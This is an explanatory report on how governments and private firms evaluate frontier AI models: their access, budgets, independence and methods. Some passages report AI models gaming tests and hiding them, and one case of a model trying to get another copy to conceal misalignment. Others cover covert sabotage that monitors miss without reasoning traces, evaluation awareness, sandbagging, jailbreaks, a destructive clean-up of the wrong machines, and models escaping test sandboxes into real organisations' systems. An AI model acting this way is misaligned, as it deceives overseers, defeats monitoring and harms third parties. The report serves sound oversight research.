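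CAISI has good reason to withhold how a model broke into a network, but it could still publish the date of the test, the version of the model it examined and its general conclusion. GAO did something similar when it disclosed that prompts had defeated the chatbots' safeguards but withheld the prompts themselves.

CAISI also had little influence when the government did act against a model. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI's staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders, and the evaluations seem to have mattered little. CAISI also played only a minor part when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

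These episodes raise doubts about how voluntary the testing is. The administration promised in its order not to create a licensing requirement, but within weeks it used other powers to stop people from using a model. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls the result a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. A company deciding whether to share its next model with the government will presumably take this into account. It might cooperate to avoid the same treatment, or worry that a bad test result would give officials a reason to act.

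CAISI's funding is another weakness. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and a loan from a federal technology fund brought the total for 2026 to about $15 million. AVERI roughly estimates that a moderate-assurance audit of one AI company costs $1 million or more, so CAISI's regular budget would pay for ten at most. UK AISI has about six times CAISI's 2026 total according to Transformer, or eight times CAISI's regular budget according to AP, and more than three times the staff.

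CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Fall took over and resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was running CAISI as acting director alongside his own job.

The office has since moved closer to the White House and changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October the administration was planning to transfer three of the office's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited those two to help manage the centre. Two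 former officials told AP of a looser arrangement, in which staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The centre has still contributed to some public guidance. It helped write ten voluntary practices, published by NIST, the NSA and CISA on 16 October, for companies whose AI agents get out of control during training or testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the guidance covers agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take, in breach of their operator's limits. The definition excludes cases where an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving, because the trick counts as an instruction. Among other things, the agencies recommend that companies use independent external auditors.

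This takes the centre beyond its usual concern with misuse by outsiders, and it will be harder to test for. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told AP that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older tests checked only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, so they would miss a serious mistake along the way.

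### UK AISI's position

Like CAISI, UK AISI can't compel a developer to hand over a model. In July 2026 it still looked like the more effective of the two institutes. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI. The comparison is imperfect, because developers choose what to include in system cards and some of CAISI's findings may be classified, but it is consistent with UK AISI having more money and staff.

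The UK AI Security Institute has more influence within its own government than CAISI has in Washington. Transformer reports that the institute's work feeds into regulation, and that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. CAISI's staff are widely regarded as among the best technical people in Washington, and include Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. But officials elsewhere in the American government have no legal duty to listen to them, and often don't seem to.

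The two institutes have a memorandum of understanding for sharing research and model tests. They also belong to an international network of government institutes, launched in November 2024, whose members include Japan, Singapore and the European Union. The network helps governments compare methods, but it can't give a member access to a model if the developer refuses.

In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from the two companies. It was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute still had some access to the two companies' work, since its results on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out the same month.

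The refusals are still a serious sign, because UK AISI had done most of what an institute can do to earn access. It had skilled staff, a good budget and a record of helping the companies by finding flaws. Britain also has less leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic than the United States does, where both are based.

### How independent is a government?

Government institutes depend little on developers for money or future work, which is the usual worry about outside evaluators. They do depend on developers for access, as the British case shows, and on politicians for nearly everything else.

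A government has its own interests in the AI industry. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which Transformer notes could conflict with CAISI's task of ensuring safety. The Trump administration wants to beat China in AI and, as AP reports, has largely trusted the industry to police itself. Earlier in 2026 it also labelled Anthropic, whose models CAISI tests, a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". An institute under political control might therefore be too lenient with the industry as a whole and too harsh with a particular company.

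The centre's direction can also change quickly. Axios had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI when Trump took office, but it kept testing models. It widened its agreements in May 2026 and had to stop publishing in June. In September, Trump asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that representatives of six companies later met administration officials and agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked AP what role government testing plays if companies are also setting up their own evaluation systems and hiring outside evaluators.

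A reasonable answer to Koepke is that a private auditor can't judge a weapons recipe against classified knowledge, but this justifies government testing in only a few fields. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center thinks the national security framing already overshadows AI's risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

The administration and its defenders have responded to the other criticisms. Asked about the pause on CAISI's reports, a White House spokeswoman said that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort". An official said staff were transferred because coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. Some outsiders told AP that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

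The point about coordination has some force, because the people deciding about Mythos and Fable in June seem hardly to have used CAISI's expertise, and advisers who work close by are harder to ignore. But working close to decision-makers doesn't make advisers free to contradict them. The critics AP cites fear that officials could alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry, and readers can't rule this out when the centre publishes no findings.

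Voluntary access also has advantages. CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models and many with safeguards reduced, which is more than it could have done by testing public products. Companies may also share more with an institute that can't punish them. But a developer can refuse access when it has the most to hide, and an institute that wants to test the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one.

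AP compares this testing with car safety regulation, in which federal researchers crash cars into walls, publish the results and set national standards. CAISI, by contrast, tests the models it is offered, no longer publishes the results and can't require anyone to act on them.

A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's existing duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. This would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre, but testing would remain voluntary. The European Union, by contrast, has given its own officials legal powers over frontier developers. Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State, but each has its own interests, and the Department of War is a customer of the AI companies.

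Requiring CAISI to publish would do more for its independence than moving it to another part of government. If it had to announce each test it completed, with the model version tested and a general conclusion, officials could still ignore a bad result but would find it much harder to hide. The same rule could require CAISI to record when a developer had refused access.

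## What METR, Apollo Research and other private evaluators test

Private evaluators mostly test for dangers that can be judged without classified information. METR measures how much work a model can do without human help, because a model that could work alone for long enough might run AI research by itself or escape its developer's control. Apollo Research tests whether a model deceives the people it works for. A few specialists, such as SecureBio in biology and Irregular in hacking, test for the same dangers as the government institutes but without using classified information.

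### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that this differs from how long the model can keep running. A model might finish a task in ten minutes that would take a person two hours.

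METR works out how long each task in a set of software tasks takes a person, often by paying contractors to complete it. The set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more. The model then attempts the tasks using a simple program that lets it run commands and read the results, and METR marks each attempt as a success or failure.

Models usually manage tasks that take a person a few minutes, and they fail more often as tasks get longer. METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to these results. One way to write it is:

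p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and k sets how steeply the chance falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A model with a long 50% horizon can still be unreliable on much shorter tasks. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. By the formula above, these figures imply that the model would complete about 70% of one-hour tasks and a little over 40% of eight-hour ones. The 80% horizon is more relevant to someone who wants to leave the model unsupervised.

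The measure also needs long tasks, which are expensive to make. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks in the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. Once a model can do most of those, the measure depends on extrapolating the curve beyond the data.

METR judges a model's risk by comparing its time horizon with the trend. In November 2025, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It had already judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to let a model automate AI research, or copy itself and keep running outside human control. Because the new model was on trend, METR considered it one of these low-risk improvements. This reasoning only works if METR can measure the horizon reasonably well.

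### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol result

METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. Sol is the flagship of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, and the other two, Terra and Luna, are cheaper. OpenAI had given METR the final checkpoint of Sol, a helpful-only version and the raw chain of thought.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same program. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

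METR normally counts attempts in which a model cheats as failures, which gave Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting these attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, which is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. When METR excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

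The estimates differ so much because METR has few long tasks, and those tasks largely determine where the success curve falls to 50%. Without the cheating attempts, METR had no data for several of the most informative tasks. Counting those attempts as successes produces a curve that hardly falls within the range METR can test.

None of the three ways of scoring the cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure gives 11.3 hours, which is too low if Sol could have done some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success treats finding a leaked answer as the same skill as doing the work. Leaving the attempts out may remove the tasks Sol couldn't do. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

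METR still concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. This was the evaluation's most important conclusion, and it is a weaker independent check than it looks because it rested largely on the developer's numbers. It is probably correct, though, since a leap big enough to automate AI research should appear in several benchmarks at once.

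UK AISI found that every model in its own analysis of hacking tests attempted to cheat some of the time, with no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried. Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 14.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Sol appears to cheat the most in METR's tests, but GPT-5.4 had a higher rate in UK AISI's. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect the rate, which would explain some of the difference.

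METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly. OpenAI avoids training its models to keep bad intentions out of their chains of thought, monitors internal use, and told METR about incidents it had found. METR reasons that a company that catches its model cheating and hiding it would probably also catch worse behavior, such as systematic power-seeking. METR would worry more about a future model that seemed much better behaved, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

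I think this is right about Sol but fragile.

Monitoring that catches clumsy cheating may still miss subtler attempts, and OpenAI reported a less clumsy case in which Sol had tried to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR also accepts that an ordinary pre-release test can't establish whether training is making models better at evading the monitors. Evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to determine this.

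This is one reason METR has moved towards assessing whole companies. METR lists no model evaluation reports between November 2025 and the one on Sol. It produced the next report, on Claude Opus 5.5 and dated 22 September 2026, in partnership with Anthropic. That is the first listed report on a Claude model since the one on Claude 3.7 in April 2025, although METR kept measuring Claude models' time horizons in between.

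### How Apollo tests for scheming

Most of Apollo's tests look for in-context scheming, in which the model finds both its goal and the conflict with its developers in the context it is given.

The tests of OpenAI's o1, which Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* dates to December 2024, follow the usual design. Researchers give the model a job and a goal, such as getting as many people as possible to ride a city's buses. While working through the files, the model learns that the people in charge have a different goal, or that a monitoring system will stop it. It also finds a way to switch off the monitor, copy itself elsewhere or alter the data. Afterwards, the researchers ask the model what happened.

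A run counts as positive if the model acts covertly to protect its goal, but not if it merely does the job badly. If the model then denies what it did, an innocent mistake is much less likely, and its chain of thought may show conclusively whether it acted deliberately.

Apollo tests for sandbagging more simply. It gives the model questions, adds a reason to answer them wrongly, and checks whether accuracy drops.

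People often object that such scenarios practically invite the model to scheme. Apollo is open about this. Its 2024 study of six models found that several could scheme when strongly nudged to pursue a goal. A positive result therefore shows that a model can scheme, but is weak evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary work. Apollo has also tried simpler tests of the abilities that scheming requires, but they did not predict the results of the full scenarios very well.

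Results have varied widely between models. In May 2025, Apollo found that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model it had studied before. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex got near-perfect scores on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research and did better than the human baselines. A month later, Apollo reported low rates of actual sabotage and deception for GPT-5.4.

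On 9 July 2026 Apollo reported finding no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than its comparison models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists these as GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and some related checkpoints. Because the finding is relative to earlier OpenAI models, it is only as reassuring as the evidence about them. Sol's accuracy also didn't fall when Apollo gave it a reason to answer wrongly.

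### When a model knows it is in a test

Researchers call a model's knowledge that it is being tested evaluation awareness. It makes honest behavior in a test much weaker evidence, because the model might act differently when it thinks nobody is watching. Capability results are less affected, since a model that completes a twelve-hour task has shown that it can do the task whether or not it knew about the test. A model that schemes in a test might be playing along with an obvious fiction, but its behavior still gives researchers something to investigate.

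Apollo Research has repeatedly reported that models recognise its tests. In September 2025 it wrote that their growing ability to do so had complicated a study of training against scheming. In February 2026 it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Longterm Wiki's *Evaluation Awareness*, a secondary source, attributes this to the model recognising tests so often that Apollo could not meaningfully assess its alignment. In May Apollo found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness of any model it had observed.

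Sol wrote that it was in an alignment test in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. Apollo can count only the awareness that a model puts into words, so this apparent reversal of the trend could mean that Sol recognized tests less often, or that it recognized them just as often but didn't write it down.

Other measurements of Sol don't settle which of these happened. On a set of test tasks, OpenAI found more "metagaming", where a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, in Sol than in GPT-5.5. METR also noticed a good deal of reasoning about the test environment, but UK AISI saw signs of awareness in only 3.2% of runs in one sabotage test and 9% in another. The groups used different tasks and counted different things, so their results may all be right.

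In one of Apollo's sandbagging assessments, Sol also completely misidentified the purpose of the test in about 70% of samples. These errors make it less likely that Sol was skilfully giving the testers what they wanted, but they also make its behaviour harder to interpret, because a model may act differently when it treats a task as a coding exam than when it treats it as real work.

As a partial remedy, OpenAI takes past conversations between users and an older model, has the new model write the last reply, and checks the replies for bad behaviour. It found hardly any metagaming in these simulations. Outside evaluators can't easily copy the method, because they don't have the conversations.

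Another approach is to measure how much a model can work out without writing its reasoning down. UK AISI estimated Sol's time horizon for this silent reasoning at 3.6 minutes on mathematics problems, up from 2.3 for GPT-5.5. This suggests that Sol can't yet plan anything very elaborate without writing out its reasoning. UK AISI also found that Sol could shape its chain of thought to some extent when asked, but not enough to make monitoring it useless.

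In a July 2026 paper, Apollo asked whether visible misbehaviour was declining because models were becoming aligned or because they were getting better at doing whatever they believed a grader would reward. It found that the reinforcement learning that developers use in production increases this reward-seeking. Apollo has also called for outsiders to assess training runs, which would give them evidence that doesn't depend on fooling the finished model.

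### Biology, hacking and jailbreaks

SecureBio tests what a model knows about biology and what it can do with that knowledge. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it used four sets of difficult questions, three sets of longer practical tasks, and open-ended conversations between the model and SecureBio's own biologists. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for these tests. Sol scored higher than any human expert on all four question sets. On the one covering knowledge held by only a handful of specialists, it scored 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5.

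The helpful-only version mattered particularly for designing genetic sequences that evade the screening DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders, because the ordinary version refused the task. The helpful-only version reliably found a known method that evaded one commercial screening algorithm, although a criminal would find the method inconvenient to use.

After the limited release, SecureBio also tested Sol's biological safeguards. Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. The system card's summary of SecureBio's work covers only Sol's capabilities. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol responded safely to about 94% of the most severe biology prompts. The two results don't conflict, because the prompts were different, but the safeguards would look stronger to someone who read only the system card.

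In some of Irregular's hacking challenges, a model must find and exploit unknown flaws in real, current software. Sol solved 19 of 197 of these and none of the hardest, but one of the flaws it found let read-only users alter or delete data in a widely used database. Irregular judged Sol about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, or slightly better.

Four private firms, which OpenAI doesn't name, spent more than a month trying to break Sol's safeguards. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a model to answer many different forbidden requests. The system card does not list Transluce among the outside testers.

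### GPT-5.6 Sol from first tests to launch

The four firms got access on 3 June 2026. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the administration wanted a restricted launch. OpenAI released Sol the next day to about 20 government-approved partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. The general launch followed on 9 July.

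An unnamed source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that CAISI tested the model before that launch and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. A White House official said that companies need no permission to release a model. CAISI has published no findings on Sol, and the system card doesn't mention CAISI's testing.

The table below combines the system card with the evaluators' own accounts.

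| Risk | Tester | Access | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | SecureBio | Several checkpoints and a helpful-only version, with biological filters off | Record scores on several tests; substantial help to some experts, with limits in judgement |
| Hacking | Irregular | Sol, in Irregular's own harness | Equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly better; weak against hardened targets |
| Hacking | UK AISI | Early access to Sol | Finished a 32-step simulated attack in 7 of 10 attempts; GPT-5.5 managed 2 of 10 |
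| Broken safeguards | Four unnamed firms | A copy of the product, the safety monitor's reasoning and live filter results | OpenAI states that it mitigated every finding before launch |
| Broken safeguards | UK AISI | The monitor's reasoning, live filter results and exact policy wording | Universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours |
| Automated AI research | METR | Final checkpoint, helpful-only version, raw chain of thought, answers about internal practice | No reliable horizon; would not fully automate AI research |
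| Scheming | Apollo Research | Sol and related pre-release checkpoints | No evidence of substantially higher risk than earlier models |
| Sabotage of safety research | UK AISI | Sol with its full chain of thought | No confirmed sabotage unprompted; continued sabotage already under way in about 1% of runs |
| Not disclosed | CAISI | Not disclosed | Not published |

The evaluators' work overlaps in hacking, jailbreaks and sabotage, and UK AISI is involved in all three areas. The overlap is useful because their results differ somewhat. Irregular found little improvement in Sol's hacking over GPT-5.5, while UK AISI found a clear one. With only ten attempts per model, some of that difference could be luck, but UK AISI's network also required a long chain of steps, which may be where Sol had improved.

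OpenAI could truthfully write that it had mitigated all the private firms' jailbreak findings. It also worked to mitigate the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. A reader who saw only the statement about the private firms might think the problem was solved.

UK AISI found that in 76% of the few runs where Sol carried on with sabotage, it did so covertly, reasoning about the sabotage without mentioning it to the user. Apollo's summary doesn't include this finding. Monitors remained effective when they had access to Sol's reasoning, but were much less reliable when they had access only to its actions.

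### What outsiders did not test

The named evaluators' published results all concern Sol. OpenAI rated Terra and Luna as High for both biological and cyber risk, the first time it had given smaller models in a family that rating. It ruled out the next level, Critical, for their hacking abilities because they are weaker than Sol. It is reasonable to draw conclusions about the smaller models' abilities from Sol's, but not about their safeguards. Luna runs without the new classifiers that monitor the internal activity of Sol and Terra for signs of a harmful answer, so tests of Sol's safeguards provide little evidence about Luna's.

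The system card also reports no outside results on chemical weapons, emotional dependence, mental health or bias. OpenAI tested the last three itself. CAISI may have tested for chemical weapons risks, since they are part of its remit, but only the government and OpenAI could know whether it did.

Outsiders also did not test how Sol behaved in daily use at OpenAI. When the company simulated its staff's coding work, Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one task in 400, by Transformer's reading. In one real incident, Sol couldn't find three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others. METR knew of such incidents because OpenAI chose to share them. The later embedded assessments might let outsiders examine Sol's daily use directly.

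Even for Sol, the results soon go out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a supplement dated 6 August, announced an updated Sol for ChatGPT, while the July version stayed in use in OpenAI's coding product. The findings above describe the July version or its predecessors.

### Who divided the work

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have planned this division of labour. METR was testing autonomy and Apollo was testing deception long before Sol existed, and SecureBio and Irregular were each founded around a single subject. OpenAI then brought these specialists together. For GPT-5, it says it coordinated outside tests across what it considered the key risk areas but let each team use its own methods.

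The system card for Sol follows the same pattern, with most outside results appearing under the headings of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Outside testers tend to assess the risks listed there rather than those OpenAI treats elsewhere, such as emotional dependence.

CAISI's role was more improvised. OpenAI called the restricted preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

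Letting evaluators specialise has worked fairly well within each subject, but less well for dangers that cross subjects. METR found that Sol cheats. UK AISI found that Sol can attack a small, poorly defended company network if it already has access and someone directs it to, and that monitors often miss its bad behaviour if they can't read its reasoning. Whether these three findings together pose a greater danger than each one alone depends on how OpenAI uses and monitors the model, and no outside evaluator was responsible for assessing the combined danger before launch.

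## How much access an evaluator needs for which conclusion

SecureBio's finding on DNA screening depended more on access to the helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol than on time. The ordinary version refused the task, so even a year with it would have helped very little.

Access therefore has several dimensions, and treating it as a single quantity is misleading. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds the number of queries an auditor can make and the computing power she can use. For example, one team might have a helpful-only model for three days, while another has the public product for six months but no documents.

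### What each kind of access adds

A tester who waits for the public release learns what customers can get from the product. But its filters may hide what the model could do without them, and usage limits may stop her from running enough tests.

Before release, evaluators usually get black-box access, which lets them send the model inputs and read its outputs but not look inside it. Charnock and colleagues use the term broadly to include access to checkpoints, helpful-only versions and the chain of thought, as well as the ability to turn filters on and off. Most of the access OpenAI gave Sol's outside testers was black-box in this sense.

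Grey-box access gives evaluators a limited view of the model's internals. They may see log-probabilities, which indicate how likely the model was to choose each word or part of a word. They can use these to calculate the chance of a particular short answer without waiting for the model to give it. They may also fine-tune the model on their own data. If the model still can't do a task after training on examples of it, that is much better evidence of inability than repeated failed prompts.

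An evaluator with white-box access can read and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. She can also use gradients, which show how a small change in one of those numbers would affect the result. Researchers have used such methods on models with public weights to find harmful behaviour that tests of inputs and outputs had missed. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried this on a closed model.

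A developer can give an evaluator white-box access through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. The main benefit of having a copy of the weights would be that the evaluator wouldn't have to trust that the interface connects to the right model.

Documents help an evaluator interpret what she finds. If she knows the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives its model, she can tell whether the model failed to answer because it didn't know or because of an instruction. She can also check her results against the company's own. In 2025 OpenAI formally confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That was better than nothing, but with the full reports METR could have checked the claim itself.

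| Access added | Conclusion it can support | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Released product | What customers can get from it | What the model could do without its filters |
| Helpful-only version, filters off | The model failed for lack of ability and did not simply refuse | Whether better prompting or more training would bring the ability out |
| Chain of thought | A wrong answer was deliberate, if the model wrote down why | What the model left unwritten |
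| Log-probabilities | How likely a particular short answer is, even a rare one | How likely a long series of actions is |
| Fine-tuning | Roughly what someone who retrained the model could get from it | Whether the model behaves differently when nobody is testing it |
| Activations and gradients | Whether the model's internal state fits what it writes | Whether the method works on unfamiliar kinds of deception |
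| Internal test reports | Whether the company's published claims match its results | What the company never tested |

### Three access levels and the European code

Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels. Their names resemble those of AVERI's assurance levels, but the access levels describe only what the evaluator receives.

| Level | Model | Information, beyond the level before | Time | Suggested use |
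|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | System prompt; topics left out of the training data; the company's statements about its own tests; a description of its safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and log-probabilities | Detailed test methods; settings for tools and data access | At least 20 business days | Models with much greater abilities than their predecessors |
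| AL3 | White-box | Full internal test reports; detailed contents of the training data; the thresholds at which filters act | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

The levels are meant to clarify what counts as "appropriate" access, which developers who sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must give outside evaluators. The code does not explain what the term means in practice, but it does mention "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. This is their own interpretation, and the European Commission may not share it. Charnock and colleagues accept that the code leaves room for disagreement and that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

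Developers have often given evaluators less time than AL1 calls for, even though its requirements sound modest. The code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. "Best practice" is a slightly odd term for something leading companies weren't doing.

Charnock and colleagues also consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. They note that developers have let outsiders fine-tune models, see log-probabilities and adjust how a model picks its words. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown UK AISI and CAISI how their safeguards work and how the filters scored particular prompts. These examples show that each kind of access is possible on its own, but they come from different models and different years. Charnock and colleagues don't show that any evaluator has had all of this access for one model.

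### What Goyal and colleagues measured

Access levels suggest that an evaluator higher up the ladder will always do a better job. Goyal and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with simulated audits. They prove no theorem. For each audit they trained a probe, a small neural network that does the auditor's job, and measured how well it did as they varied three things:

- how far into the audited model it could see
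- how many queries or transcripts it had
- how large the probe itself was

In the paper's title, "compute" refers to the size of the probe, whereas an evaluator of a frontier model would usually use the word for the computing power available to run the model. "Access" ranges from the model's output inward through its hidden layers, the successive stages of its computation, but doesn't include the weights or the training data.

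For one task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models and had the probe estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people on average. Access to the models' internals reduced the probe's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, whereas more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap between two groups is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can see without access to the internals.

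Another task was to catch a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it would rank a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probe did no better than guessing, however many queries were used. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the probe had access to the raw number behind each prediction, by another 0.06 with the last hidden layer, and by 0.05 with the first.

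The task most relevant to frontier AI was detecting lies by four language models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The probe scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and access to one hidden layer. Access to each further layer added 0.01 or less.

Those probes were trained on models that were sometimes instructed to lie. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on other kinds of lies, the average score with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model changes its answer because the user seems to intend harm, probes for two of the models did about as well as guessing. More access made the results for this kind worse, probably because the probes had learned details specific to their training lies.

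Access to a model's internals may not settle whether it is scheming. Evaluators can easily collect examples of lies they instructed a model to tell. They care more about lies a model tells without being instructed to, but they have few confirmed examples of those.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor can sometimes trade one resource for another. Charnock and colleagues, who are more sceptical, think deeper access can partly make up for a short testing window, but that some flaws will remain very hard to find without access to the model's internals, even for someone who has the whole training dataset. The experiments support both views. Extra queries largely made up for limited access when measuring group differences, but they didn't help at all when an auditor had to detect manipulation from bare predictions.

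The exchange rates probably don't carry over to frontier testing, because none of the tasks measured a dangerous ability and two used tiny models. The researchers also knew the right answers in every case and could train their probes on them. A rule on access should start from the question the evaluator has to answer, because a single level of access for every test will give some evaluators too little and others secrets they don't need.

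### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a model does something harmful in a share p of its runs. The chance that a single run goes by without it is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent runs all do is (1 − p)^n. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once must bring that down to 0.05, which gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

An evaluator needs about 300 runs for something that happens in 1 run in 100, and about 30,000 for something that happens in 1 in 10,000. When the probability per run, p, is small, the number of runs needed is close to 3/p.

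The same calculation limits what an evaluator can conclude when she finds nothing. After 300 clean runs, she can say with 95% confidence only that the behaviour occurs in fewer than about 1 in 100 runs. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and customers start a million runs a day, the behaviour will still occur about 100 times a day.

Completing 30,000 runs is manageable if each is a short question and answer, but agentic tests take much longer. According to Anthropic, some hacking exercises that Claude models attempted in 2026 lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each. At 20 hours a run, one copy of a model running continuously finishes eight runs in a week. An evaluator with a week would therefore need about 38 copies running at once for 300 runs, and 3,750 copies for 30,000. With 20 business days, the evaluator would need about 900 copies for 30,000 runs, which is still more than most outside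 evaluators could pay for or supervise.

Short windows also make each run worse. In three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed for technical reasons, so they mostly find the obvious problems. They may also give each run less computing power. OpenAI notes that when UK AISI raised the budget for its simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. A model that fails on a small budget may therefore succeed on a larger one, but larger budgets mean fewer runs for the same money.

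Some long-term arrangements avoid the rush before a launch. For example, UK AISI has tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse as a continuing project not tied to one release.

More testing time doesn't help if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. If a model misbehaves in 1 in 100 runs in deployment but never when it detects a test, a million clean runs in a test it detects would not show how it behaves in deployment. An evaluator who suspects this, as Apollo often has, needs other evidence, such as the model's activations or records of real use.

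### When tests reached real systems

Evaluators measure the hacking ability of capable models with the models' filters off, and several of these tests went wrong in the summer of 2026.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its own tests had broken out of an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records of 141,006 runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had reached the internet from exercises built by Irregular and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

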